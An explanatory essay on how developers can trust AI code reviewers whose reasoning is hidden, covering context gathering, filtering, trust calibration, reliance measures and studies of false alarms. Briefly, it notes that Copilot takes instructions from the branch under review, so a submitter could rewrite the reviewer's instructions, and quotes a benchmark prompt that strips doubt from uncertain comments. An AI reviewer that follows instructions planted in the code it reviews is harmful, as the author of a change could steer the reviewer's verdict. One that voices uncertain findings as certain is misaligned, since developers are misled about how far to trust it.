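# Trusting an AI code reviewer whose reasoning is hidden

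## What does an AI code reviewer do, and what does it hide?

An AI code reviewer uses a large language model to read a proposed change to a program and comment on it, much as a colleague would. Its comments point out bugs, security holes and awkward code, usually in fluent prose next to the relevant line. Some comments are wrong, and the developer has to decide whether to act on each one while seeing very little of the process that produced it.

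Code review is much older than AI reviewers. Most teams keep a program's text files in a shared repository, along with a record of every change. To change the program, a programmer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a request to add the edits to the main version. The pull request appears as a diff, which shows the lines removed and added, with a few unchanged lines around them. Somebody other than the author reads the diff, comments on particular lines, and either approves the change or asks for more work. This catches defects and spreads knowledge of the code around the team. But the diff shows only a small part of the program, and whether a change is correct often depends on files that the diff leaves out.

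AI tools now do much of this reading, at least in some companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at around half. The company had told its engineers to double their output with AI and let them use the tools without limits, so its figures are probably towards the high end. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) looks at open-source projects and reports that, in those that adopted AI review gradually, AI agents (models that can also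 call tools, such as a file search) reviewed an average of 36% of pull requests in the most recent period, compared with 8% for the simpler language-model reviewers before them.

*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say...* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey. It had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. In the survey, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that the same agents wrote, and 74% said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags.

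Two measures of a reviewer's quality are precision, the share of its comments that are correct, and recall, the share of the real problems in a change that it reports. Suppose a change contains ten real problems and the AI reviewer posts eight comments. Six each identify a different real problem, and two are false alarms, which report problems that do not exist. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Raising one tends to lower the other, because a tool that posts only the comments most likely to be correct raises fewer false alarms but misses more real problems. A developer can work out the precision by checking every comment, but working out the recall requires a list of all the real problems, which nobody has while the change is still under review.

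### From the diff to the comment

In an invented example, a programmer at an online shop deletes a line that checked whether a customer has an address on file, because she believes the sign-up form already requires one. The AI reviewer comments that the shipping calculation will now crash for customers without an address.

To produce that sentence, the tool first had to collect context, meaning the text that the model would read. The context always includes the diff, but the rest varies widely between tools. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 16 popular review tools that run on GitHub, a code-hosting site. Eleven of them added information such as the title and description of the pull request. The most popular one sent only the diff, file by file, and could split large changes to fit a size limit. The study describes the tools as they were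 in January 2025, and commercial products now go further. GitHub states that its Copilot code review analyses the entire repository and can use material from a team's issue tracker and documentation. CodeRabbit runs older, rule-based checkers during the review and passes their findings to the model as hints. In the shop's case, it matters a great deal whether the context included the code for the sign-up form, because missing context is one source of false alarms.

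The tool then adds instructions, and the combined text is the prompt. In a sample configuration that Sun and colleagues reproduce, the instruction is one line: "Please check if there are any confusions in the following code diff:". Commercial prompts are presumably much longer, and they include rules the team has written and stored in the repository.

A large language model is a program with a huge number of numerical settings, called weights, which its maker adjusts by training it on very large amounts of text and code. Given a prompt, the model computes a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how random each pick is, so the same diff can yield different comments on two runs. The model can write a review this way without running the shop's code, although an agent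 may be able to run it with a tool.

An AI code reviewer generates a list of candidate comments. In Anthropic's Code Review product, several agents work on a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue. A verification step then checks the candidates against the behaviour of the code and drops those that look like false alarms. Later steps remove duplicates and rank the remaining findings by severity. Customers can make the filter stricter, for example by requiring any claim about behaviour to cite a file and a line. CodeRabbit's customers can choose how many comments they see by selecting Quiet, Chill or Assertive.

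Finally, the tool posts the remaining comments on the lines they concern. Anthropic says its reviews take 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average. GitHub says Copilot usually takes less than 30 seconds, and estimates that a review costs $0.05 to $5, depending on the level of effort. Two comments that look much alike can therefore come from very different amounts of work.

### How a rule-based checker differs

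Programmers had automatic checkers long before language models. A static analyser examines code without running it and checks it against a fixed set of rules. GitHub's Code Quality product scans pull requests with one such analyser, CodeQL, which marks each finding as an error, a warning or a note.

A static analyser might have warned the shop that a value which can be empty is used in a calculation without a check. Such a warning names the rule that triggered it, so the programmer can look up the rule, see which pattern it matches, and decide whether the pattern does any harm here. If she runs the same version again on the same code, she gets the same warning. Static analysers also raise many false alarms, but she can usually trace them to a cause, such as a rule that is too broad or doesn't account for a check in another file.

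Unlike a warning from a rule-based tool, an AI reviewer's comment has no specific rule behind it. It may come with an explanation that reads like a rule, but the model generates that explanation the same way it generates the verdict, one fragment of text at a time, and the stated reasons may or may not be the real ones. The distinction between the two kinds of tool is also less clear than it used to be. When CodeRabbit passes a rule-based warning to its model as a hint, a comment in the model's words may have started from a rule.

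### Four things a developer may not see

The model's internal computation is the most obvious thing hidden. The model does an enormous amount of arithmetic between receiving the prompt and producing the comment, and none of it has labels a person could read.

The context behind a review is easier to overlook. Copilot uses GitHub's automation service to gather material from the whole repository. If that service is unavailable or fails, GitHub still generates a review without the extra context, so two comments posted a day apart may be based on very different amounts of material. Copilot also takes its custom instructions from the branch under review, not from the main version. This makes new instructions convenient to test, as GitHub says, but it also lets someone submitting a change alter the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. In July, Copilot began reading three more kinds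 of instruction file (GitHub, 2026), so files that a team wrote for other AI tools may now shape its reviews.

An AI code reviewer also hides the candidate comments that its filter removes. When it posts nothing about a function, the model may have found nothing to report, or it may have generated a correct warning that a later step discarded. A developer who sees only the posted comments can't tell which happened. Some filtering only makes comments less visible. For example, CodeRabbit's Quiet setting moves minor comments to collapsed sections of the summary, where a developer can still find them.

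The last thing hidden is how the reviewer changes over time. GitHub describes Copilot code review as "a carefully tuned mix of models, prompts, and system behaviors", does not let customers choose the model, and warns that it may use models which an organization has not enabled for Copilot's chat. Anthropic tunes its reviewer using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that developers leave on comments. Vendors do announce some changes, mostly those that customers can see or configure. But a tool may change enough between spring and autumn that what a developer learned about how often it is wrong no longer applies.

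Disclosure would fix part of this. One form of it is open weights, where a model's maker lets anyone download the file of numerical settings. A team that ran such a model itself could keep one version as long as it liked, so the model would not change unannounced. The team could also repeat a review with one file added or removed and see whether a comment still appeared. It could study the model's internal computation, though it could not read that computation as it would a rule. Open weights would not reveal which files went into a particular prompt or which candidate comments the filter dropped, because the software around the model determines both.

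Published prompts would show the standing instructions, including any that tell the model what to leave out, and a dated history would show when those instructions changed. But a published prompt is only a template, so it doesn't include the context added for a particular review or the discarded candidates. To see those, a developer would need a log of the individual run with the model's full input and output.

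Some of the 16 tools that Sun and colleagues studied let a team set the model and the prompt in a configuration file that anyone on the team can read. But 13 of the 16 relied on OpenAI's models for their reviews, so a visible prompt often went to a model that the team could not inspect. The sample configuration also uses whatever version of the review tool is current, so the maintainer's edits to the tool take effect without any change to the team's file.

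In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity, which help to sort these cases by cause. The first is deliberate secrecy, as when a company guards its methods. The second is lack of expertise, since reading code is a specialist skill. The third comes from the nature of machine learning, in which a system tunes a very large number of quantities at once and does not reach its results in steps that suit human reasoning. Commercial prompts, filters and choices of model mostly fall under secrecy, and a vendor could disclose them if it wished. Lack of expertise is a smaller obstacle here than in most uses of AI because the people who receive the comments can read code, although few of them could interpret a model's weights. The internal computation belongs to the third kind and would stay obscure even to an expert with full access.

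### What the products show beside a comment

By late 2026, the main products show much more than a comment. Copilot labels comments as high, medium or low severity, a feature GitHub (2026) introduced in May, and where possible suggests an edit that the developer can apply with a couple of clicks. If a comment drew on an outside data source or one of the team's added skills (stored instructions for a particular task), a line at the bottom names it. GitHub also links each review to a session log that lists the tools the reviewer called. This gives users a partial record of the context, probably more than many of them know they have.

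Anthropic's reviewer marks each finding as important, a nit (a minor point), or a bug that predates the change. A collapsed section under each finding, headed "Why this was flagged", gives a reason and an account of how the reviewer verified the problem. CodeRabbit sorts its comments into categories, such as functional correctness and performance, and into five levels of severity from critical to informational. It also gives the whole pull request a "Merge Risk" rating with a short explanation. Qodo, another vendor, lists the rules, skills and material from other repositories that a review used.

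Neither GitHub nor Anthropic lists among these items a confidence score, meaning a number for how likely the comment is to be correct. A severity label, which is easy to mistake for a confidence score, rates how bad the problem would be if it were real, so a false alarm about a crash can carry the highest label. Confidence can still affect which findings are reported. At its lowest effort setting, the version of Anthropic's reviewer that developers run on their own machines reports only its highest-confidence findings. However, in the findings list that some applications display, each entry has a location, a one-sentence summary and sometimes a category tag, but no confidence score.

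The programmer at the online shop could ask a human colleague why he thought the address might be missing, and whether he had looked at the sign-up form. She can't question either product this way on a pull request. GitHub says that Copilot does not see replies to its comments, and Anthropic says that replying to one of its reviewer's findings does not prompt a response.

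## What does it mean to trust a reviewer the right amount?

The programmer at the online shop can't question the tool's comment or see most of how the tool works. Trust is an attitude, in this case her expectation that the tool's comments will be right. Reliance is an action, such as restoring the deleted line because the comment recommended it. Trustworthiness is a property of the tool and depends on how often it is right about code like hers, whatever she thinks of it.

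### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and ship navigation systems. Later work on AI advice borrows much of its vocabulary. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They use a framework from social psychology in which a person's beliefs about a machine shape her trust in it, her trust shapes what she intends to do, and she acts on that intention if circumstances allow. A heavy workload or confidence in her own skill can change what she does without changing what she thinks of the machine.

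The shop's programmer may think the comment is probably mistaken and restore the line anyway, because an unnecessary check does almost no harm. Another developer may think highly of the tool but still dismiss its comment on a file he wrote that morning.

Asking developers whether they trust a tool is a poor way to find out what they do with its comments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so what they said accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in code review in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. Their 34 participants gave the highest trust ratings to the version of an AI reviewer that gave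 the fullest explanations, but they agreed most often with a version that explained less.

Trust also matters only while the programmer has some doubt. If she creates a test customer without an address and sees the shipping page crash, she knows the comment is right and no longer has to trust the tool about it.

### How closely trust should follow the tool

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. They connect these to misuse and disuse, two kinds of failure that Parasuraman and Riley described in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation when one shouldn't, and disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew failed to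 step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

For an AI code reviewer, misuse means relying on it too much and applying comments that are wrong. Disuse means relying on it too little and rejecting comments that are right, and a team may even stop reading the comments. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that designers often produce them by forgetting how rare the problem they want to detect is. Suppose a program has 1,000 sound functions and 10 with a bug. Even a tool that catches 9 of the 10 bugs and wrongly flags only 5% of the sound functions will post 59 warnings, 50 of them false, so a developer could reasonably ignore most of its warnings.

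Calibration in this sense is about the overall level of trust. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. Suppose an AI reviewer is right 95% of the time about code contained in a single function and 35% of the time when the answer depends on other files. If two thirds of its comments are about single functions, it is right 75% of the time overall. A developer who gives every comment a 75% chance of being right has the correct average. But her trust has no resolution, so she will believe the cross-file comments far too readily.

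They also distinguish two kinds of specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it depends on the particular part or mode of a machine. For example, a developer might trust an AI reviewer's comments about crashes but discount its comments about performance. Trust has high temporal specificity when it changes as the machine's ability changes from moment to moment. This is difficult with a tool like Copilot code review, because a developer who doesn't notice that a review lacked its usual context has no reason to trust that review less.

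Lee and See write that trust in a machine can rest on its performance (what it has done so far), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). People also infer one from another, for example by guessing from a good record that the method must be sound. An AI reviewer's process is mostly hidden and its purpose is fairly obvious, so the developer has to rely heavily on its performance. Lee and See cite research suggesting that trust with a single basis is fragile, which may help explain why a few bad comments can put a team off a tool.

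### Trust for the right reasons

A developer can also trust a reviewer the right amount by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) calls trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. In the paper's example, a person trusts a model because its interface is polished. A company with a large budget may well produce both a good interface and a good model, so the model may never let this person down. But the person would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) draws the same distinction and notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

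Jacovi and colleagues describe an experiment based on this definition. Researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure again. The more their trust changes, the more of it is warranted. For an AI code reviewer, researchers could keep the layout and writing style fixed while replacing the model with a weaker one. If developers believed the comments as much as before, their trust probably came from the style. This matters because vendors change models without asking their customers.

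Jacovi and colleagues also insist on stating what someone trusts a system to do, which they call a contract. A developer might trust an AI reviewer's precision, meaning that the problems it reports are usually real, or its recall, meaning that it reports most of the problems there are. A tool may deserve only one of these kinds of trust. A developer who has learned that the posted comments are nearly always right may start to treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is fine, but the posted comments don't show how many problems the reviewer missed.

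Even if the contract is "its comments are correct," users need to know more than how often the reviewer is right. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, but whose mistakes follow a pattern. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, a user can tell when to believe the model, although its accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in correctness depends on knowing what separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

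"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" describes two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a system really reasons and finding that it reasons as it should. Extrinsic trust comes from observing its behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. When an AI reviewer's reasoning is hidden, a developer has little basis for intrinsic trust, unless the reasons printed beside a comment are the real ones. She can still have extrinsic trust, but it is warranted only if the cases in the record resemble the cases to come. A good record on small web applications is weak evidence of how the same tool will do on the control software for a pump.

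### When to ignore, check or apply a comment

A developer with calibrated trust can estimate well how likely a comment is to be right, but what she should do about the comment also depends on the stakes. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate this, though real developers don't make such calculations.

Suppose a comment reports a problem and proposes a fix. Let *p* be the chance that the comment is right, *b* the benefit of fixing a real problem, *h* the harm of applying a wrong fix, and *v* the verification cost, meaning the time it takes to find out whether the comment is right. Measure *b*, *h* and *v* in minutes of work, and assume for now that checking always gives the true answer. On average, the developer's options then yield the following:

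- Ignoring the comment yields 0.
- Applying it unchecked yields *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h*.
- Checking it, and applying it only if it is right, yields *pb* − *v*.

Checking a comment keeps the full benefit *b* if it is right and avoids the harm *h* if it is wrong, but takes effort *v* either way. Checking beats ignoring the comment when *pb* is greater than *v*, or *p* is above *v*/*b*. It beats applying the comment unchecked when the average harm it prevents, (1 − *p*)*h*, is greater than *v*, or *p* is below 1 − *v*/*h*. So checking is the best option when *p* lies between *v*/*b* and 1 − *v*/*h*.

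If fixing a real problem now saves 60 minutes later and a wrong fix wastes 30 minutes, the table gives the best option for several verification times.

| Verification cost | Ignore when *p* is | Check when *p* is | Apply when *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | below 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.83 | above 0.83 |
| 10 minutes | below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.67 | above 0.67 |
| 20 minutes | below 0.33 | never | above 0.33 |

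When checking takes 20 minutes, the two ends of the checking band meet at one third, where all the options yield zero. If it takes longer, the best option is always either to ignore the comment or to apply it without checking.

Suppose an AI reviewer has a precision of 75%, and a developer knows nothing else about the comment in front of her. If checking takes 5 minutes, she should check, because that yields 40 minutes on average and applying the comment unchecked yields 37.5. If checking takes 10 minutes, it yields only 35, so she should apply the comment unchecked. Her trust is the same and equally well calibrated in both cases, but the right action differs. So a developer who applies a comment without checking it isn't necessarily trusting the tool too much.

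The band also depends on the stakes. If the comment reports a security hole that would take up 600 minutes if ignored, a five-minute check is worthwhile whenever the comment has more than about a 0.8% chance of being right. If a wrong fix would waste only 4 minutes, applying the comment is always better than spending five minutes checking it, and with *b* at 60 the developer should apply it whenever its chance of being right is above about 6%. The shop is probably in this second position, because an unneeded address check does little harm, although hundreds of them would make a program harder to read.

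Resolution also has value in this model. Consider the AI reviewer that is right about single functions 95% of the time and about cross-file questions 35% of the time. If checking a comment takes 5 minutes, a developer who can't tell the two kinds apart should check every comment, for an average gain of 40 minutes per comment. One who can tell them apart should check only the cross-file comments and apply the rest unchecked. Her average gain is about 42.3 minutes, and she makes only a third as many checks.

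Real checks can go wrong. Suppose the developer recognises a right comment nine times out of ten, but also accepts one in five of the mistaken ones. Checking now yields 0.9*pb* − 0.2(1 − *p*)*h* − *v*. With the original stakes and a five-minute check, the band in which checking is the best choice narrows from 0.08–0.83 to 0.18–0.63. The comment with a 75% chance of being right is now better applied unchecked, because checking it yields only 34 minutes. Even if checking took no time, it wouldn't be worth doing above a chance of 0.8, because she would lose more by rejecting right comments than she would save by catching mistaken ones.

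How often a check fails depends on what the developer looks at. If she reads only the diff, and the tool went wrong because the answer was in another file, she will probably make the same mistake. Such a check takes time and adds very little. Each check improves her estimate of *p* for later comments by teaching her a bit more about how often the tool is right, a benefit the model also leaves out.

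### Why the rate of agreement is not enough

Researchers need a way to tell from people's behaviour whether they rely on advice well. One common definition, according to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), is that people rely appropriately on an AI system when they agree with it when it is right and disagree when it is wrong. But somebody who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer alone, in which case researchers can't tell from the agreement how she treats advice.

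Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, avoid this problem by asking people to decide before they see the advice and again afterwards. They discard the cases in which the first decision already matched the advice and calculate two measures from the rest. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to correct advice after a wrong first decision. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep a correct first decision after seeing wrong advice. Someone who always judged the advice correctly would score 100% on both.

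In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, which the researchers had selected so that the AI system was wrong about half of them. The group that saw the advice without any explanation gave up a wrong answer for right advice in about 30% of cases (a relative AI reliance of 29.59%). They gave up a right answer for wrong advice in about 28% of cases, and kept it in the rest (a relative self-reliance of 71.87%). These similar rates of switching look more like a general reluctance to switch than an ability to recognise bad advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the self-reliance score as a sign that people could often tell when the advice was wrong.

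These measures carry over to code review fairly well. The author of a change usually believes that the code works, so a comment reporting a bug contradicts her first judgement. Relative AI reliance is then roughly the share of right comments that she acts on, and relative self-reliance the share of false alarms that she rejects. (She may never have considered the point at all, in which case "first judgement" is a generous description.)

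Suppose that two developers each receive 80 comments, of which 60 are right and 20 are wrong, and that each applies 60 of them.

| | Right comments applied | Wrong comments applied | Agreement rate | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 60 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Second developer | 45 of 60 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 75% | 25% |

Both developers agree with the tool 75% of the time, which is exactly its precision, but the second developer's choices are no better than chance. A manager who looked only at the agreement rate might conclude that both trust the tool the right amount. With the stakes used earlier, and ignoring time spent checking, the first developer gains 60 hours and the second gains 37.5. Applying all 80 comments without reading them would have gained 50 hours.

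Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these failings in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define the level of reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI system when it disagrees with her. They compare her results with those of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the same information. Part of any shortfall comes from following the advice too often or too rarely. The rest, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. The second developer in the table follows the advice as often as the first, so her entire shortfall is discrimination loss.

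Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school entrance test with AI advice. The participants followed the advice more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from following the advice on the wrong questions, so telling them to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

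Any single figure can hide this problem, even one that sounds better than an agreement rate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. When most advice is right, people can raise such a score just by following more of it. Schemmer's pair of measures makes this easier to detect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than explanations that highlighted features of the case, and with lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

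The pair also has a weakness, because it grades decisions by how they turned out. A developer who applies a comment with a 95% chance of being right has made a sensible choice, but if the comment turns out to be wrong, the measure counts her choice as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues accept that a perfect score is out of reach in practice because some errors follow no pattern. Researchers have not settled on an alternative, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds limited research on the validity of the various measures.

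A team can rarely calculate either measure outside an experiment. A pull request shows whether the developer acted on a comment, but usually not what she thought of the code beforehand or whether the comment was right. The agreement rate is the easiest figure to collect, but a team can't use it to tell the two developers in the table apart.

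## Why does a mistaken comment look like a correct one?

Whether a review comment is right can depend on code that neither the diff nor the comment shows. Take the deleted address check again, this time at two online shops, one selling books and the other furniture, that use the same function to calculate shipping costs. In Python, `None` is the value that means "nothing here" (many other languages call it null), and a program that asks for the country of a missing address stops with an error. At each shop, a programmer deletes the line that guards against this:

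```diff
 def shipping_cost(customer, basket):
-    if customer.address is None: return None
     zone = ZONES[customer.address.country]
     return basket.weight * RATES[zone]
```

The AI reviewer posts the same comment at both shops: "`customer.address` may be `None` here. Without a check, `shipping_cost` will crash for customers with no address."

At the bookshop, every part of the program that calls this function checks the address first. The checkout page, for example, has these lines in another file:

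```python
if customer.address is None:
    return ask_for_address(customer)
cost = shipping_cost(customer, basket)
```

No customer without an address ever reaches the calculation, so the comment is a false alarm. The furniture shop has the same checkout page, but it also has a background job that runs every night and emails people who left something in their basket:

```python
for customer, basket in abandoned_baskets():
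    cost = shipping_cost(customer, basket)
    send_reminder(customer, basket, cost)
```

Some of these people never entered an address, and the job doesn't check. It will crash, so the comment is right.

The diff and the comment look the same in both cases, so a developer who reads only those has to give both comments the same chance of being right, however experienced she is. If 40 out of 100 shops with this diff had a caller that skipped the check, her best estimate that the comment is right would be 40% at both shops. The AI reviewer is in the same position if its context included only the diff. In that case, its comment at the furniture shop is correct by luck, because the model never read the file with the nightly job.

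### Why the deciding facts are missing

By default, a diff includes only three lines before and after a change, according to *LAURA* (2025), which proposes a way to give AI reviewers more context. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real false alarm much like the bookshop's. CodeRabbit posted a warning labeled "Critical" that a web page would keep loading more questions forever. The developer replied that the page requests more only if the server has indicated that there are more. The diff showed the page's code but not the server's.

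An AI reviewer can also miss a problem because it hasn't seen all the relevant code. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) mentions a null check that was unnecessary because another function already made it. ChatGPT could not have recommended removing the check, because the pull request didn't change the other function, so the model never saw it.

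Sometimes the code that shows a comment is mistaken is very close to the code it flags. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) quotes a thread in which a developer answered a warning about a possible input problem with "4 lines above is the check and handling for this use case." So a false alarm doesn't prove that the tool lacked the relevant code, because the model may have had it and misread it.

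Other facts are not in any file. In another thread from the same study, the team had discussed a null value and preferred a runtime error to code that handled the null. This can be sensible, because a crash makes a fault obvious, but an AI reviewer could read the whole repository without learning of the team's preference.

Project conventions are partly written down and partly habit. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Some said that AI tools miss important context more often in old codebases, where outdated practices remain alongside the recent ones that a change should follow. One interviewee worked in a repository with 22,000 to 25,000 projects and doubted that an AI tool would find the one that showed how the team did something.

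A model that lacks the specific facts can fall back on advice that is usually good. *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation* (Sun, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of a new function that deletes a software build. The human reviewer noticed that the function used an outdated version of an interface. Given only the diff, the model recommended checking that the build exists before deleting it, advice that fits almost any function that deletes something. When the researchers added a similar file from the same pull request, the model also pointed out the outdated version. Models even reject correct code for breaking requirements that nobody set, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents.

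Rules of thumb are harder to notice because they often give the right answer. In *High Agreement, Shallow Reasoning*, Amorim, Fortunato and colleagues (2026) showed two models 146 pieces of Java code before and after a programmer had tidied them, and asked which version was better. ChatGPT 5-mini agreed with the human reviewers 91.8% of the time. The researchers traced the models' disagreements with humans to missing context, overgeneralising and relying on surface rules of style. The human reviewers had favoured the tidied version in every pair, so a model that always chose the newer version would have scored 100% without understanding the code.

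The wording of a comment rarely reveals these weaknesses. A colleague at the bookshop might have written "I haven't looked at what calls this, but…", and the programmer would have known what to check. A language model can write fluently whether or not its context contained the file needed to judge the code, and its instructions may remove any doubt. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, includes a prompt for a model to revise its own review. The prompt includes the line "When in doubt, KEEP the issue" and an instruction to make vague comments more specific. An issue the model was unsure about could therefore reach the developer in more precise words, with no sign of the doubt. Commercial tools may use different instructions.

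### False comments, and true comments that don't matter

The bookshop's comment is false, because it predicts a crash that can't happen. The team that preferred an error at run time seems to have received a true comment that didn't matter to it. Reading the right files would show that the first comment is false, but no amount of reading would show that the second is useless, because that depends on what the team wants.

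Lin and colleagues provide some evidence of how common each kind is. They collected 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that had drawn a reply from a developer, in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. They sorted a sample of the replies by hand and had a language model, GPT-5.1, sort the rest. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the remaining 7.3% started a discussion between people. The rejected comments break down as follows:

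| Why the developer rejected the comment | Share of 17,500 rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem did not exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen an imperfect solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred a different way of writing the code | 18.3% |
| The point lay outside the purpose of the pull request | 10.0% |
| Somebody had already dealt with it | 4.7% |

Lin and colleagues count false, out-of-scope and already-handled comments as invalid, for a total of 58.0%. But out-of-scope comments can be true. If we group them with the comments about deliberate choices and preferences, 52.0% may have been true but didn't matter, compared with 43.3% that were false.

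Developers also rejected 35.8% of comments about functional defects as invalid, compared with 25.1% of comments about maintainability. Over the two years, the invalid share of rejections fell by about 0.3 percentage points a month, while the share that clashed with developers' intentions or preferences rose by the same amount. This is consistent with the tool getting better at analyzing code but not at predicting what developers wanted, although there was no statistically clear trend in false alarms alone.

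These figures are based on what developers wrote, and developers replied to only about 9% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects. A programmer at the furniture shop who had forgotten about the nightly job would reject the warning as a false alarm, and the study would count it as one.

### What developers did with 54,713 comments

Cynthia and colleagues examined 54,713 comments by GitHub's Copilot, the AI code editor Cursor, and OpenAI's Codex, including comments that nobody answered. The comments came from 341 popular Python repositories, each with at least 1,000 pull requests and 50 contributors.

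| | Copilot | Cursor | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of its comments that developers resolved | 72.9% | 67.2% | 54.8% |
| Comments resolved | 33,265 | 4,554 | 1,242 |
| Comments posted | 45,668 | 6,778 | 2,267 |

The paper's abstract describes 72.9% as Copilot's share of all resolved comments. Its table shows that developers resolved 72.9% of Copilot's comments. Copilot's share of all resolved comments was about 85%.

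The table doesn't rank the tools by accuracy, because a comment counts as resolved when someone on the project marks its thread that way, whether or not the comment was right. The tools also comment on different things. About 88% of the resolved comments by Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, compared with 18% for Copilot, which also often commented on documentation and alternative ways to write the code. A developer can accept better wording in the documentation without finding out how the program behaves.

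The period the study covers is also unclear. The researchers say they collected the data in early 2026 and kept projects with at least one pull request created after December 2024, when the newest tool they considered came out. But they also say they limited the analysis to pull requests created up to December 2023. At least one of these dates is probably wrong, and the resolution rates may describe versions of the tools that no longer exist.

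Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved, and only 1,056 of these, or about 7%, drew any reply. For the rest, there is no record of whether the developer found the comment wrong, found it unimportant or never read it. The researchers sorted a sample of 470 discussions by hand:

| What the developer's reply showed | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left the thread open | 114 |
| The code reflected an intentional design decision | 112 |
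| The suggestion was incorrect | 67 |
| Disagreed with the comment or questioned it | 39 |
| Needed further discussion | 36 |
| Passed the work to a colleague or an AI agent | 31 |
| Put the change off until later | 25 |
| Accepted a known trade-off | 19 |
| The code already contained the fix | 12 |
| Dismissed the comment as of little value | 11 |
| Fitted no category | 4 |

Developers agreed with the comments in the largest group, so an unresolved thread is weak evidence of a mistake. Of the 112 design decisions, 64 concerned code the developers had written to suit the project's particular circumstances, 37 concerned behaviour they intended, and 11 were matters of preference. Of the 67 incorrect suggestions, 63 got a fact wrong or reported a problem that didn't exist, and 4 relied on something the model had made up.

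The missed fixes and incorrect suggestions total 79 comments that were false about the code. The known trade-offs and design decisions total 131 comments that may have been true but didn't matter to the project. As with CodeRabbit, less than half of the comments in the two groups combined were false.

Responses differed between core developers, whom the researchers defined as the most active fifth of contributors to each project, and everyone else. Core developers cited a design decision in 81 of their 284 discussions (29%), compared with 31 of 186 (17%) for the others. They called the suggestion incorrect in 11% of their discussions, compared with 19% for the others. Core developers may be quicker to recognise a comment that conflicts with a decision because they helped make the decision, though they may also have received different comments. A newcomer who gets the same comment may have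 no way of knowing that the decision exists. Newman and colleagues' interviewees said they turned to AI more often to understand a pull request when it was in an unfamiliar part of the code, where they would be least likely to notice such a conflict.

Cynthia and colleagues also tested whether features of a comment predicted how developers responded to it. They counted a comment as useful if a person resolved it or wrote that they had acted on it. Of the comments with an inline code suggestion, which a developer can apply directly, 75.5% were useful, compared with 64.6% of those without one. An inline suggestion was the strongest predictor, raising the odds of a useful result by a factor of about 1.6 with other features held constant. But this may be because suggestions save developers effort, and incorrect suggestions are just as easy to apply.

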